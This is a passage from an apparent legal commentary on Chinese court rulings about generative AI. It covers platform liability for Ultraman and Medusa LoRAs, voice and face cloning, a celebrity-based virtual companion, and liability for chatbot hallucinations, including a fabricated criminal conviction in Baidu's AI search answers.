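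Suppose the weights in one part of the model form a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. Adjusting each weight separately would take another million numbers. A LoRA instead uses two smaller tables, one 1,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 1,000, which hold 16,000 numbers in total. The software multiplies them to produce a full-size table of adjustments, then adds it to the original weights. These adjustments are much less flexible than a million independent ones, but they are usually enough for one character's face and costume.

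About twenty pictures can be enough for training. The software typically adds random noise to a picture, has the model try to remove it, and changes the extra numbers slightly to reduce the error. Over many rounds, these changes push the model towards what the pictures have in common, such as Ultraman's eyes and chest armour. Users need little skill. On the Hangzhou platform, they uploaded pictures, chose a base model and adjusted some settings, according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, which summarises the court's own account.

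The finished LoRA is a small file that anyone can combine with the same base model. Someone who has never seen the training pictures can select it, ask for the character on a beach or in a business suit, and get a recognisable picture nearly every time.

### The Hangzhou platform's defence

SCLA, which had also sued Tab, filed the Hangzhou case on 20 February 2024, twelve days after the Guangzhou judgment, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS. The defendant, Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, ran a platform whose name YaoWang's *Landmark Ruling On AI-Generated Content And Copyright Infringement In China* (2025) translates as Tentacle AI.

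Tentacle's users could generate pictures and train LoRAs, then publish, download or share them. Some had made Ultraman LoRAs, and the platform displayed these LoRAs and the pictures made with them on its homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works". In Chinese, "IP" commonly means a popular franchise, so the second heading in effect promoted other people's characters.

SCLA asked for 300,000 yuan, as it had in Guangzhou. It also wanted Tentacle to stop the training and publishing of Ultraman models, delete every related model, picture and file, and block unauthorised use of the character and its keywords across the platform.

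Tentacle argued that it was a neutral host. It said that it had built its service on other developers' open-source models and supplied no training pictures, and that users chose what to upload and could use the tools for many lawful purposes. It also said that its user agreement covered intellectual property and that it removed infringing content after notice. It therefore claimed the same protection that Article 1195 of the Civil Code gives a forum.

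### Why the infringement was contributory

The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024. SCLA's copyright claim relied on the right to make a work available to the public online, which the Guangzhou court had declined to rule on. Putting a work online without permission directly infringes this right. The Hangzhou court rejected direct infringement because Tentacle's users had uploaded the training pictures and decided what to generate and publish, and it found no evidence that the platform had provided the works jointly with them.

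The two rulings conflict less than their labels for the infringement suggest, because the Guangzhou finding of direct infringement concerned different rights and Tab's users had supplied no pictures of Ultraman.

Contributory infringement requires fault. The court said that Tentacle did not necessarily have to review users' training pictures or what they published, so hosting infringing material did not by itself make it at fault. The court weighed several factors to decide whether Tentacle should have known about the particular infringement and failed to take reasonable precautions, which would put it at fault.

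The court first considered the service and how it made money. A developer that releases an open-source model provides a general tool and may earn nothing from a picture of Ultraman. Tentacle had adapted such models for particular uses and sold the service to the public. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that users paid for memberships and points, and that the platform rewarded them for publishing models, sharing links and inviting friends. Because Tentacle profited directly from the service, the court expected it to know more about how people used it.

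The next factor was how obvious the infringement was. Ultraman is famous, and the infringing pictures appeared on the homepage and on the covers of the LoRAs, so Tentacle's staff could find them without searching through private files.

The court then considered what the platform could foresee. A model's pictures are usually unpredictable, but an Ultraman LoRA reliably reproduces the character, and any user can apply it repeatedly. The file is also on the platform before anyone uses it, with a cover picture that shows what it does. The red-flag rule therefore fits a published LoRA much better than it fits a chatbot's answer.

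Finally, the court looked at Tentacle's precautions. The user agreement stated that the platform would not review content users uploaded and published. Tentacle claimed to have a takedown system, but the evidence did not clearly show a complaints channel in a reasonably prominent place. After SCLA sued, Tentacle blocked Ultraman content and began checking for intellectual property problems. The court took this as proof that Tentacle could have taken these steps earlier.

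That last inference is fair when the precaution is as simple as a platform checking its own homepage. It would be awkward as a general rule, because any platform that improved its filters after a lawsuit would supply evidence against itself.

### The award and the appeal

The court awarded SCLA 30,000 yuan (about US$4,200), including its reasonable expenses. This was three times the Guangzhou award but a tenth of what SCLA had asked for. According to Ma and colleagues, Tentacle had to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs that users had published, stop offering those LoRAs, and take effective measures to prevent further infringement.

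The court refused to order the deletion of everything connected with Ultraman. Users could lawfully keep pictures on the platform for private study or enjoyment, and the copyright owner or its licensees might use the platform themselves.

In explaining this refusal, the court also said that training on other people's works could count as fair use. CMS calls this the first Chinese judgment to accept that argument, but the court excluded training meant to use a work's original expression, which describes an Ultraman LoRA fairly well. It also ordered the published LoRAs deleted. In *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, an analysis for the law firm Jincheng Tongda, Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin (2026) add that the Copyright Law permits unlicensed use only in listed situations, none of which clearly covers AI training.

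SCLA appealed because the lower court had not upheld its separate claim of unfair competition. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected the appeal on 30 December 2024. It reasoned that competition law supplements copyright law and should not be used to judge the same infringement twice. The platform produced Ultraman only when users supplied Ultraman material, and nothing showed that it had sought an unfair advantage. According to Hogan Lovells, the appeal court also treated the measures Tentacle took after the lawsuit as a sign of a proactive attitude, whereas the lower court had used them as evidence of fault.

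The finding of contributory infringement became final, but it received little scrutiny on appeal. As Cai and Qiu explain, SCLA had challenged the judgment mainly over unfair competition, and the appeal court expressly declined to comment on fair use.

### The Medusa case in Shanghai

Medusa is a character in *Battle Through the Heavens*, a Chinese animated series based on a popular web novel. A user of an AI image platform took more than twenty screenshots of her and used the platform's "train LoRA" function to make two models. After the models passed an automated check, the user published them and offered them for sale. Other users could then generate pictures that closely resembled Medusa.

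The copyright owner sued both the user and the platform. It alleged that the platform had hosted and recommended several LoRAs of characters from the series, according to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*.

On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court held the user liable for copying the character and making it available online. It ordered the user to pay 30,000 yuan in damages and 20,000 yuan towards the owner's costs. The user, an individual, therefore owed 50,000 yuan in total, which was more than the company owed in the Hangzhou case and five times what Tab owed.

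The court did not find that the user had infringed the right of adaptation. It held that the user had contributed too little creative effort for the LoRA and its pictures to be works, so they could not be adaptations. By that reasoning, the seven pictures that the Guangzhou court treated as adaptations would either be copies or not infringe at all.

The platform owed no damages. It had not taken the screenshots or trained and published the models, and the court considered its precautions reasonable. Before the lawsuit, the platform had warned users about intellectual property, provided a way to report infringements, and checked models before publication. According to a newspaper report reproduced in OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), once the platform received the court papers, it took down all its Medusa models, added keywords to its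 filter, and informed its overseas platform.

The user appealed, and the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the result on 29 April 2026. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) confirms that the platform remained free of liability. According to Cai and Qiu, the appeal court accepted that the platform had provided only technical services. It also thought that a platform paying ordinary attention would not notice the infringement, because deciding whether the pictures were too similar to the original took considerable judgement.

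The appeal court changed one part of the reasoning, holding that training a LoRA on pictures does not by itself infringe the right to copy them, because the file holds a statistical compression and not the pictures. Under its ruling, copying occurs only when the LoRA produces something substantially similar at a user's request. The person who trained it was still liable, even though other people might type the prompts. This places responsibility on whoever supplied the character. In a case like Tab's, responsibility would therefore fall more on the developer of the underlying model than on the person who typed "Ultraman".

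### Which facts changed the result

Both platforms let users train and share LoRAs, and both removed the infringing ones after a lawsuit. Four facts favoured the Shanghai platform, though the courts did not single out one difference as decisive.

| | Hangzhou: platform liable | Shanghai: platform not liable |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Ultraman, famous and easy to recognise | Medusa, less widely known and with an ambiguous name |
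| Display | Infringing pictures on the homepage and under "IP Works" | A general "anime zone" |
| Review before publication | User agreement said there would be none | Automated check |
| Complaints | No clearly visible channel | Report button on model pages |

Zhao Chenxi and Ruan Kaixin (2026), in *如何认定AI模型生成平台的著作权侵权责任*, emphasise the first difference. They argue that only fans of a particular kind of animation would know this Medusa, and that the name could also refer to the Greek monster, a song or a plant. Their point about the name is convincing, but their claim that only such fans would know the character is weaker, since the series topped Tencent Video's chart of paid shows in the first half of 2025. Staff who ran an anime zone could be expected to have heard of it, even if most people had not.

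The display also matters, because a platform that promotes a character can hardly claim not to have noticed it. MLex's *China's AI copyright rulings diverge on platform fault, align on liability baseline* (2025) interprets the two rulings as separating neutral services from more active participants. Cheng Nian, a lawyer quoted in the newspaper report, goes further and thinks a platform may become a content producer itself if it opens a section for a particular character or steers users towards generating it. An anime zone is closer to that than a blank prompt box is, but it covers thousands of characters and may include original ones.

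Tang Ruoyu, a judge from the Jinshan court, described the law more simply at a press conference in November 2026. According to 上观新闻's *AI侵权怎么判？金山发布白皮书* (2026), he said that an AI platform owes no damages if it acts promptly after a copyright owner notifies it. Tentacle would have won under that rule if it responded to the lawsuit quickly enough, but it lost because the red-flag rule applies even without notice.

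### Are a report button and a contract clause enough?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, attribute the Shanghai platform's success to its complaints system and the intellectual property clauses in its user agreement. A company could add both quickly, and neither stops anyone from training a model on someone else's character. The Medusa user evidently ignored the agreement's warning. A complaints system also leaves the copyright owner to search for infringing models, and removal may come too late. If a platform allows downloads, as Tentacle did, people can keep using saved copies of a LoRA after the platform removes the original.

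Courts and many lawyers reply that a platform cannot inspect every upload. Ma and colleagues say that a duty to screen all training pictures and prompts would overburden platforms and hold back the industry. Uploads are numerous, and a reviewer cannot tell from a picture whether the uploader drew it, has a licence or wants it only for private study. Zhao and Ruan argue that AI platforms should follow much the same rules as older internet services, since the platforms' computing power has many lawful uses.

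The reply is a good argument against checking everything that users upload, but a much weaker one against checking the models they publish. There are fewer published models, each has a name and usually sample pictures, and each may generate thousands of infringing images. The Shanghai platform already checked models when users published them. Cheng recommends using software to screen the models' names, tags and sample pictures. Cheng also recommends warning users prominently when they open the training function, because they are more likely to read a warning there than in a long user agreement.

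Infringement is also easier to correct with a LoRA than with an ordinary model. A platform that hosts an infringing LoRA only has to delete a file. It doesn't have to change the underlying model, which Xiong Qi would sometimes require.

The Hangzhou judgment also limits how far a platform can rely on cheaper precautions, such as contract clauses and a takedown system. Tentacle, too, said that it had both. Even if it had proved that its complaints channel was easy to find, it would have struggled to explain the pictures on its homepage. The precautions in the Shanghai case were enough partly because the court there did not consider the infringement obvious.

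This leaves less famous creators with the weakest protection. A platform has to notice Ultraman without being told, but an illustrator whose character has a few thousand fans must find the LoRA and report it, probably without a legal department's help. The platform can't reasonably be expected to recognise the character before then. After a valid notice, though, it could compare new models with the pictures in that notice, so that the illustrator does not have to keep reporting the same character. A keyword filter would be a poor substitute for a character with a name like Medusa, because it would also block people looking for the Medusa of Greek myth.

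## Beijing Internet Court decisions on voices, faces and virtual companions

The Beijing Internet Court's best-known AI ruling, Li v. Liu of November 2023, concerned copyright in an AI-generated picture. Li had used Stable Diffusion, an image model, to make a photo-like picture of a young woman at dusk. Liu, a blogger, cropped out Li's watermark and used the picture in an article. The court held that Li owned the copyright. Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan, according to *科技法治典型案例集* (2026), a casebook from a Beijing Communist Party office. The ruling sets no duties for AI providers, because no AI company was a party to the case.

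The court's rulings on what AI companies owe other people mostly concern personality rights, such as those in a person's name, likeness and voice.

### A voice actor's cloned voice

Yin, a voice actor, found that videos on several well-known apps used an imitation of her voice. She traced the imitation to a text-to-speech product, which reads out whatever a user types.

Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. The media company gave the audio to a software company, which built the product from one of her recordings and sold it through a cloud platform. A reseller ordered the product for an app company, which connected to it through an API and offered the voice unaltered to its users. Yin sued all five companies for 600,000 yuan, according to a case summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

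The Civil Code has few rules on voices. Under Article 1023, courts apply the rules on likeness to them, with the necessary changes. Since a likeness has to be recognisable as a particular person, the court required the same of the synthetic voice. A voice meets this test if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it to a particular person by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. The judges examined the product in court and found that it closely matched Yin's voice on all three.

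The media company relied on its copyright, as CIPLawyer's *China's first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024) explains. The court held that this copyright did not include a right to let others make an AI version of Yin's voice. Similarly, Article 1019 of the Code requires the owner of the copyright in a portrait, such as a photograph, to get the sitter's consent before publishing it. Separate consent matters even more for a voice because a clone, unlike a recording, can read text the actor never agreed to read, including work she would otherwise have been paid for.

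A court in Hangzhou's Binjiang district reached the same conclusion in a case reported in June 2026. 每日商报's *离职员工的声音被AI化用于虚拟角色配音* (2026) describes how a company asked Zhou, an employee, to record material for an AI voice project, which it said it urgently needed for internal tests. Zhou asked about a contract and a fee but got no clear answer. After Zhou left, the company used the cloned voice for a virtual character in livestreams, shopping centre displays and items on the gaming platform Steam. Zhou's employment contract gave the company the intellectual property in Zhou's work, but the court held that this did not cover personality rights. Even taking part in a recording session for AI training was therefore not consent to commercial use. The court awarded Zhou 20,000 yuan and a written apology.

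### Which of the five companies paid

The Beijing court ruled on Yin's claim on 23 April 2024.

| Company | Role | Damages | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media company | Supplied the recordings | 250,000 yuan, jointly with the software company | No |
| Software company | Made and sold the synthetic voice | 250,000 yuan, jointly with the media company | Yes |
| App company | Offered the voice to its users | None | Yes |
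| Cloud platform | Hosted the software company's sales | None | No |
| Reseller | Ordered the product for the app company | None | No |

The media and software companies were at fault because they had used Yin's voice for AI without her permission. The app company had also infringed her rights, but it did not know the product was unauthorised. It had paid a reasonable price and had reason to believe its supplier held the necessary rights. The court therefore found it not at fault and awarded no damages against it, but still ordered it to apologise.

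The court also found that the cloud platform and the reseller were not at fault. According to the court's September 2025 collection of AI cases, Yin had asked only the software and app companies to apologise, so the judgment doesn't show whether a reseller could owe an apology. The court didn't need to order anyone to stop, because the products were already off the market.

The court awarded 250,000 yuan (about US$35,000), 25 times what Tab had to pay in the Guangzhou Ultraman case. It considered the price of similar products and how often people had played this one. Nobody appealed. In May 2025 the Supreme People's Court named the ruling a typical case, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025).

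### How recognisable a voice must be

The software company had used only Yin's voice, which made the claim unusually easy to prove. In December 2024, a court in Chengdu dismissed a claim that was harder to prove.

A voice actor surnamed Shi said that an AI voice called "Meng Shuai" was a clone of his own. His tests found the voices 88% to 95% similar. The company replied that the same testing service had found a man's voice and a woman's over 60% similar. The court gave the scores no weight and, after listening to the voices, decided that the general public would not connect Meng Shuai with Shi. It added that Shi had to tolerate similarities within reasonable limits.

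Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, criticises the court for not making the company disclose its training data. The company did produce a recording contract and an authorisation for someone else's voice, according to the Beijing casebook. But neither document rules out that it also used Shi's voice.

The "general public" test is the more serious problem. Most people can't name the actor who reads an audiobook or an advertisement, but the producers who hire voice actors often can, and a clone may take away the work those producers provide. The Beijing test allows for this by including people in the relevant field. Even the lawyer who represented the company in Chengdu, writing in the casebook, suggests considering recognition within the industry for people who work with their voices.

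An appeal court in Shanghai was more favourable to voice actors on 29 September 2026. A company had used a synthetic voice in an online promotion, and Wang, a voice actor, recognised it as hers. The company said it could not trace the training material because the employee responsible had left. An expert compared 28 acoustic measurements of the two voices and found that 24 differed by less than 10%. According to 看看新闻's *配音员声音被AI“偷”走，上海首例AI合成声音侵权案终审宣判* (2026), Wang had also shown that her recordings were publicly available online. The court then expected the company, which controlled the data, to prove where it came from, and held the lack of proof against the company.

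This seems fairer than the Chengdu approach because an actor cannot inspect a company's training data, while the company can easily keep a record of it. Wang won, but she received 50,000 yuan of the 300,000 she had asked for, partly because she had a modest following. Three weeks earlier, the Supreme People's Court had told courts nationwide to protect identifiable voices and faces against AI copying, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

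Companies that own famous characters can also sue for unfair competition. A voice-changing service had cloned the voices of 63 characters from the game *Genshin Impact* and sold them as voice packs. It argued that the law protected only the identifiable voices of real people. According to 央广网's *“克隆”游戏《原神》角色声音被判罚* (2026), a Shanghai court held that copying the characters' voices and appearance together was unfair competition, because customers would assume a connection with the game. The service was also liable for using the game's artwork and animation, and it owed the game company 750,000 yuan in total.

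### A virtual companion based on a celebrity

In an earlier case, (2020) Jing 0491 Min Chu 9526, the Beijing Internet Court considered how far a company is responsible for what its users create. The defendant ran a bookkeeping app in which users could create an "AI companion" by giving it a name and a picture and choosing its relationship to them, such as partner, sibling or parent. Many users based theirs on the same celebrity and uploaded his photos.

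The company's algorithm sorted companions based on the celebrity by relationship and recommended them to users other than their creators. Users also contributed text, photos and animated expressions for a character through a "training" function. Some users helped review these contributions, and the software filtered and sorted them. When someone chatted with the companion, the app picked material that suited the topic and the character, including stickers with the celebrity's face and flirtatious lines.

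The celebrity sued the company. The court held that it had used his name and likeness without permission. It also found a breach of his general personality rights, which protect dignity and personal freedom, because strangers could assign him any relationship with them and feel that they were really interacting with him. (The effect on the users themselves is now a matter for separate rules on companion chatbots.)

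The court treated the company as a content provider, not a neutral technical service like a forum that hosts users' unlawful posts, even though the company had not uploaded the photos or suggested this celebrity. The court reasoned that the company had used its rules and algorithms to organise and encourage users to produce the infringing material, then used that material to run the app's main feature. It ordered the company to apologise publicly and pay compensation for financial loss and distress. The company appealed but later withdrew the appeal.

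The recommendations are the strongest evidence for this conclusion, since they spread the celebrity's companion to people who had not asked for it. "Encouraging" users is a much vaguer standard, because almost every app encourages uploads. If the app had only let people save a name and picture for their own use, the company would have had a much better claim to be a host.

The app drew on material users had supplied. In a modern companion service, a language model writes the replies, which gives the company even more influence over what the character says. The ruling is less useful as a guide when a user asks a general chatbot, once, to talk like a celebrity, because the provider has not built a feature around that person, stored the character or recommended it to anyone.

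### Face-swap templates and digital performers

Two other rulings in the court's 2025 collection concern what services must do about faces and digital characters.

In the first, a company turned videos by Liao, a blogger who performs in historical Chinese style, into templates for a face-swap app. Paying members could put their own faces into the scenes. The company had already replaced Liao's face with someone else's but kept the make-up, hairstyle, clothes, movements and camera cuts.

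The court found no breach of Liao's right to their likeness, because viewers would recognise the person whose face replaced Liao's, and anyone could use the same costume or lighting. But to make the templates, the company had collected videos of Liao's face and used software to blend Liao's features and expressions with those of the new face. This was processing of personal information without Liao's consent, and the company had to apologise in writing and pay compensation for distress.

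The company argued that it had not processed any personal information itself because another firm supplied the face-swap technology. The court rightly rejected this defence, because the company had chosen the videos and decided what to do with them. A provider that buys in its AI tools therefore still needs consent for the faces it processes with them. It needs that consent even if it removes the face from the finished product, if it needed the person's facial data to make it.

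The second case was about two digital performers, computer-generated characters that appear in videos much as human actors do. Sun, who had worked for one of the companies that created them, sold models of both on an online marketplace without permission. The court held that the characters were works of art protected by copyright and ordered Sun to pay 15,000 yuan.

The court did not hold the marketplace liable. The marketplace said that it had reviewed uploads, made regular checks, blocked keywords, provided a complaints channel and acted promptly once notified. The court considered the type of service, how far the marketplace had intervened in the content, whether it profited directly, and how well known the characters and the infringing models were. The marketplace's claim that it could hardly have recognised the performers is open to doubt, since one character had more than 4.4 million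 followers. But it had not made the models, and the accounts of the case give no indication that it promoted them as Tentacle promoted Ultraman.

### A company that only resells a voice

In these cases, the court generally placed liability on whoever designed or controlled the infringing use. The software company decided to clone Yin's voice, the bookkeeping app's owner built the system that collected and circulated the celebrity's photos, and the face-swap company selected Liao's videos. The marketplace was much less involved in what Sun sold.

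The court applied similar reasoning to a bookseller that had not made any AI content. The bookseller had commissioned an online promoter, who advertised its parenting books with footage of a well-known education expert and an AI imitation of the expert's voice. The court held the bookseller jointly liable with the promoter because it profited from the videos and was able to review them.

The app company in Yin's case is harder to fit into this pattern. It had a good deal of control, since it chose the voice, built it into its own product and could have removed it at any time. But it owed no damages because it had reasonably trusted its supplier, so damages must also depend on what a company knew or should have known.

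A small firm that buys a synthetic voice and resells it to audiobook makers should not owe damages under the Beijing ruling if it pays a normal price and has no reason for suspicion. Its defence would be much weaker if the price was implausibly low or the supplier advertised the voice as a particular actor's. It would also take a serious risk by continuing to sell the voice after the actor complained, because it could no longer say that it didn't know.

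The court did not require buyers to ask for the speaker's written consent, so a buyer that can rely on a normal price has little reason to check further. If the supplier is bankrupt or abroad, the actor may get an apology from the reseller but no money from anyone. Asking for consent would be a small burden when a voice comes from a single speaker, but much less practical when it is blended from hundreds of people. Small firms also can't easily tell whether a consent document is genuine.

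A court elsewhere might not focus on the reseller's purchase. Tab also used another company's model, but the Guangzhou court judged it by its own breaches of the Interim Measures. A cautious reseller would therefore keep proof of the speaker's consent and follow the Interim Measures.

### Beijing cases in 2026

Several newer cases are against people who use AI tools or publish the results. In March 2026 a Beijing court, apparently the Internet Court, ruled against a user who had made AI-generated videos about a deceased livestreaming host. The videos falsely claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol and had been pressured to stream for 15 hours a day. The user had also failed to label the videos or cite sources. The host's agency sued over the damage to its own reputation. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), the court held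 that users must check AI-generated content before they publish it, and ordered the user to apologise and pay compensation.

Faces in AI-made short dramas have become a frequent cause of disputes. In the same month, the Internet Court concluded the actress Dilraba's case against two media companies over a drama that used an AI-generated figure resembling her to attract viewers. Zheng Chao (2026), in *AI “盗脸”，不能只靠事后追责*, also cites the court's view, in a dispute over an AI face-swap drama, that a generated face does not have to match the real one exactly to support a claim, as long as the general public or a particular group can recognise the person. A producer therefore can't avoid a claim by slightly changing an actor's nose or chin.

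These rulings leave open what the provider of the image tool has to do. Zheng mentions tests by the news site The Paper in which several tools produced easily recognisable portraits of celebrities from their names alone. The virtual-companion ruling does not settle this, because the app's users had supplied the pictures. The Guangzhou Ultraman case is closer, because a name was also enough to produce the images there.

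A pending case may clarify the legal position of platforms that distribute such dramas. The actress Zhao Liying has sued the operator of Hongguo, a popular short-drama app, along with its parent company Douyin and an individual. Zhao's side says dramas on the app used her facial features without permission and put her likeness on their covers. *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (Li, 2026) reports that the Mentougou District People's Court in Beijing scheduled a hearing for 10 November. The court had not ruled by 23 November, according to *AI短剧“盗脸”病，及早治* (Li Xiaopeng, 2026).

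A week after the hearing, Hongguo announced that by October it had blocked, removed or required changes to 43,992 works suspected of misusing someone's likeness. It said it had intercepted 99% of them on its own initiative. The company can cite these figures as proof that it takes care, but Zhao can argue that a platform able to find so many copied faces should have noticed hers on a cover. The Hangzhou courts drew both kinds of inference from Tentacle's filters.

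## False outputs: hallucinations, invented crimes and fake reviews

An output can also cause harm because it is false, even if it copies no one's work, voice or face. Sometimes a model produces falsehoods that nobody wanted, or a company builds a tool to produce them.

### The campus that didn't exist

On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus that the university doesn't have. When Liang objected, it repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if it was wrong. After Liang gave it the admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot conceded the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

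Liang sued, but asked for only 9,999 yuan. According to People's Court Daily, he argued that the error had made him miss a chance to apply and that he had spent money checking the facts and going to court. The court dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed.

Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026, but Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* and CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by KWM lawyers, put it in December 2025. December is much more likely, because the court announced on 29 December that the judgment had already taken effect. A first-instance judgment normally takes effect only after the 15-day appeal period, so the parties probably received it by mid-December. Much of the press picked up the story in January.

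The court found that the company did not owe Liang the 100,000 yuan because the chatbot's offer was not the company's own "declaration of intent", a statement by which someone takes on a legal obligation. It gave four reasons. An AI system is not a person in law, so it cannot serve as a company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model to set or convey a promise of its own. It had never indicated that it would honour whatever the model generated. And neither common understanding nor business custom made it reasonable for Liang to rely on a randomly generated offer.

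This reasoning is a stronger defense for a general chatbot than it would be for a sales chatbot. An airline that sets up a chatbot to quote fares and approve refunds is using it to convey the airline's own terms, and customers have good reason to believe them.

### Why the answer was a service and not a product

The court treated the chatbot as a service, as the Interim Measures do, and applied the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code rather than product liability. Product liability would have helped Liang because it doesn't depend on fault.

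The court gave several reasons against strict liability. A general chatbot has no specific purpose, so there is no clear standard for inspecting it. Its answers are not normally dangerous in the way the Code requires for strict liability. The provider cannot foresee or control each answer well enough. Strict liability might also burden the industry too heavily, a concern that Dai, Li and Yuan (2026) also note in their summary of the case in *Product Liability and Safety*.

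The point about quality standards is slightly at odds with the filing system, which requires providers to pass tests with numerical thresholds. The court counted the model's completed filing and safety assessment as evidence of care, according to CTILS. But the filing tests mainly look for banned content, so they are unlikely to show whether a chatbot gets university campuses right.

The point about control is weaker, because a bottling plant cannot predict which of its bottles will explode either, and product liability still makes it pay for the one that does. The real difference is that people can ask a chatbot about anything, and most of its errors hurt nobody. In a comment published with the case, the head of the court's cross-border trade division made the related argument that a product has a fairly fixed function and range of risks, while each output is a unique response to an open-ended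 request.

The distinction probably won't cover every use of generative AI. Xu Wei expects product liability to apply once a company builds the technology into a physical device, such as a humanoid robot.

For claims about text, though, the ruling means the claimant must also prove that the provider was at fault. Suppose a chatbot gives a student the wrong application deadline and she loses a place. Under product liability, she would have to show that the answer was defective and that it caused her loss. Under the fault rule, she also has to show that the provider failed to take a precaution it should have taken.

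Liang would probably have lost either way. He produced no evidence of loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially influenced his decisions about applying. Any loss would also have been purely financial, which the court treated differently from an injury to property or reputation. A claimant with a purely financial loss cannot use the harm itself as evidence that the provider acted wrongfully, and must identify a duty that the provider breached.

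### Three levels of care

The court said that a provider's duty of care shifts with the technology and its uses. It then set three levels.

A provider's strictest duty is to review toxic, harmful and illegal content rigorously. The court did not extend this duty to ordinary inaccuracies, because no provider could check every answer.

A provider must also make the limits of its service clear by telling users, in a conspicuous place, that its answers come from AI and may be wrong. If a question involves someone's personal safety or property, a standing notice is not enough, and the provider should give a direct warning at the right moment. Liang's chatbot carried notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the conversation window, and the court accepted these as sufficient. That finding is fairly generous, because the chatbot kept repeating that it was right and small print does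 little to offset that.

To improve accuracy, the provider must use methods common in the industry, so that its service is about as reliable as the market average. This standard helps define the accuracy duty in the Interim Measures. The company had used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents and the model bases its answer on them. The court said it would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

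A standard based on the market average rises as models improve, without any new rule. But it also lets the industry set the standard it is judged by. If every popular chatbot makes the same kind of mistake, a user harmed by one of them will struggle to show that its provider failed to meet that standard.

### A lawyer and somebody else's conviction

The invented accusation against Ms Li, the dentist, closely resembles a real case. In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for his own name on Baidu, China's best-known search engine, and found suggested searches about whether he had gone to prison, for how long and when he got out.

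Red Star News's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) reports that Li Xiaoliang sent a lawyer's letter to Baidu's legal department on 27 September. He also complained by email and through a company hotline and a Beijing government hotline. Baidu replied to some of these complaints, but he says the false material kept coming back. On 30 September he searched for how many years "lawyer Li Xiaoliang" had been sentenced to. Baidu's AI answer, which appears among the search results, gave his sentence as three years for causing an explosion, next to a photo of him in his lawyer's robe.

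The answer linked to a criminal judgment against someone called Li Xiaoliang, so the AI had apparently attached another man's conviction to the lawyer's face rather than inventing the crime. It sometimes answered similar questions correctly. When the lawyer had asked how long ago he left prison, it had replied that he was a practising lawyer and that it had no information about him ever being in prison.

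Li Xiaoliang sued Baidu in the court of Nanjing's Jiangbei New Area, which found that the company had defamed him. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. People's Court Daily appears to have been referring to this case when it contrasted Liang's defeat with a ruling against a provider whose AI had made up a criminal charge.

In its defence, Baidu first said that the content came from other websites and that it had dealt with the problem once it received the court papers. It later argued that models in 2024 were poor at telling apart people with the same name, and that it could not have foreseen the error. It also blamed the question, which had asked about a prison sentence. Li Xiaoliang replied that he had only clicked on a search that Baidu suggested, which is a good answer because Baidu's own product had supplied the wording. The courts nevertheless held that the suggestions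 themselves did not infringe his rights.

The courts found Baidu at fault because it had used AI to combine the text and the photo into a new and plainly damaging statement about an identifiable man. Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) reports that the appeal court regarded Baidu as the producer and publisher of the answer. Baidu therefore owed a higher duty to check it than a company that only passes on other people's content.

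Li Xiaoliang asked for 150,000 yuan for lost working time, damages for distress, and an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, but he got only a written apology. Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) explains that the court refused compensation because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial measures. The Civil Code lets courts weigh the degree of fault in cases like this, but the age of the technology doesn't change how much the false answer harmed him.

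Baidu did not send the apology within the ten days the judgment allowed, so Li Xiaoliang had to apply for enforcement. He had received it by 22 September 2026, when Baidu's application for a retrial was still pending. By then Baidu's chatbot had stopped answering questions about him. When a reporter asked who he was, it gave no information, though it answered questions about other lawyers. Li Xiaoliang has said he may sue over that too, since the apparent block hides accurate information about him and about anyone who shares his name.

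### Why only Baidu was liable

Both courts applied the fault rule, and neither claimant received any money. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) also reads the Nanjing decision as not imposing strict liability. But the facts of the two cases differed in almost every way that matters under the fault rule.

| | Liang | Li Xiaoliang |
|---|---|---|
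| False statement | A university had an extra campus | A named lawyer had a criminal conviction |
| Interest at stake | Money | Reputation |
| Harm | Not proved | Inferred from the seriousness of the statement |
| Complaints before the lawsuit | Within the conversation | Letter and other complaints to the company |
| Provider's main argument | It had warned users and used standard methods | The technology could not do better |
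| Outcome | Claim dismissed | Written apology |

The most important difference is probably the kind of statement. A provider can easily anticipate that people will search for someone's name together with words like "sentenced", but not every question they might ask about universities. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, told Legal Daily that false accusations of this kind are a high-risk category that Baidu was able to guard against. In his view, it doesn't matter whether Baidu could foresee this particular answer. Zhang Linghan, Fang Huiying and other scholars suggest lighter checks for everyday information and much stricter ones for anything about crime, where a provider should rely on authoritative databases or several independent sources.

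Baidu could have prevented most of the damage more simply, by attaching a photo only when it had reason to think that the photo and the text were about the same person.

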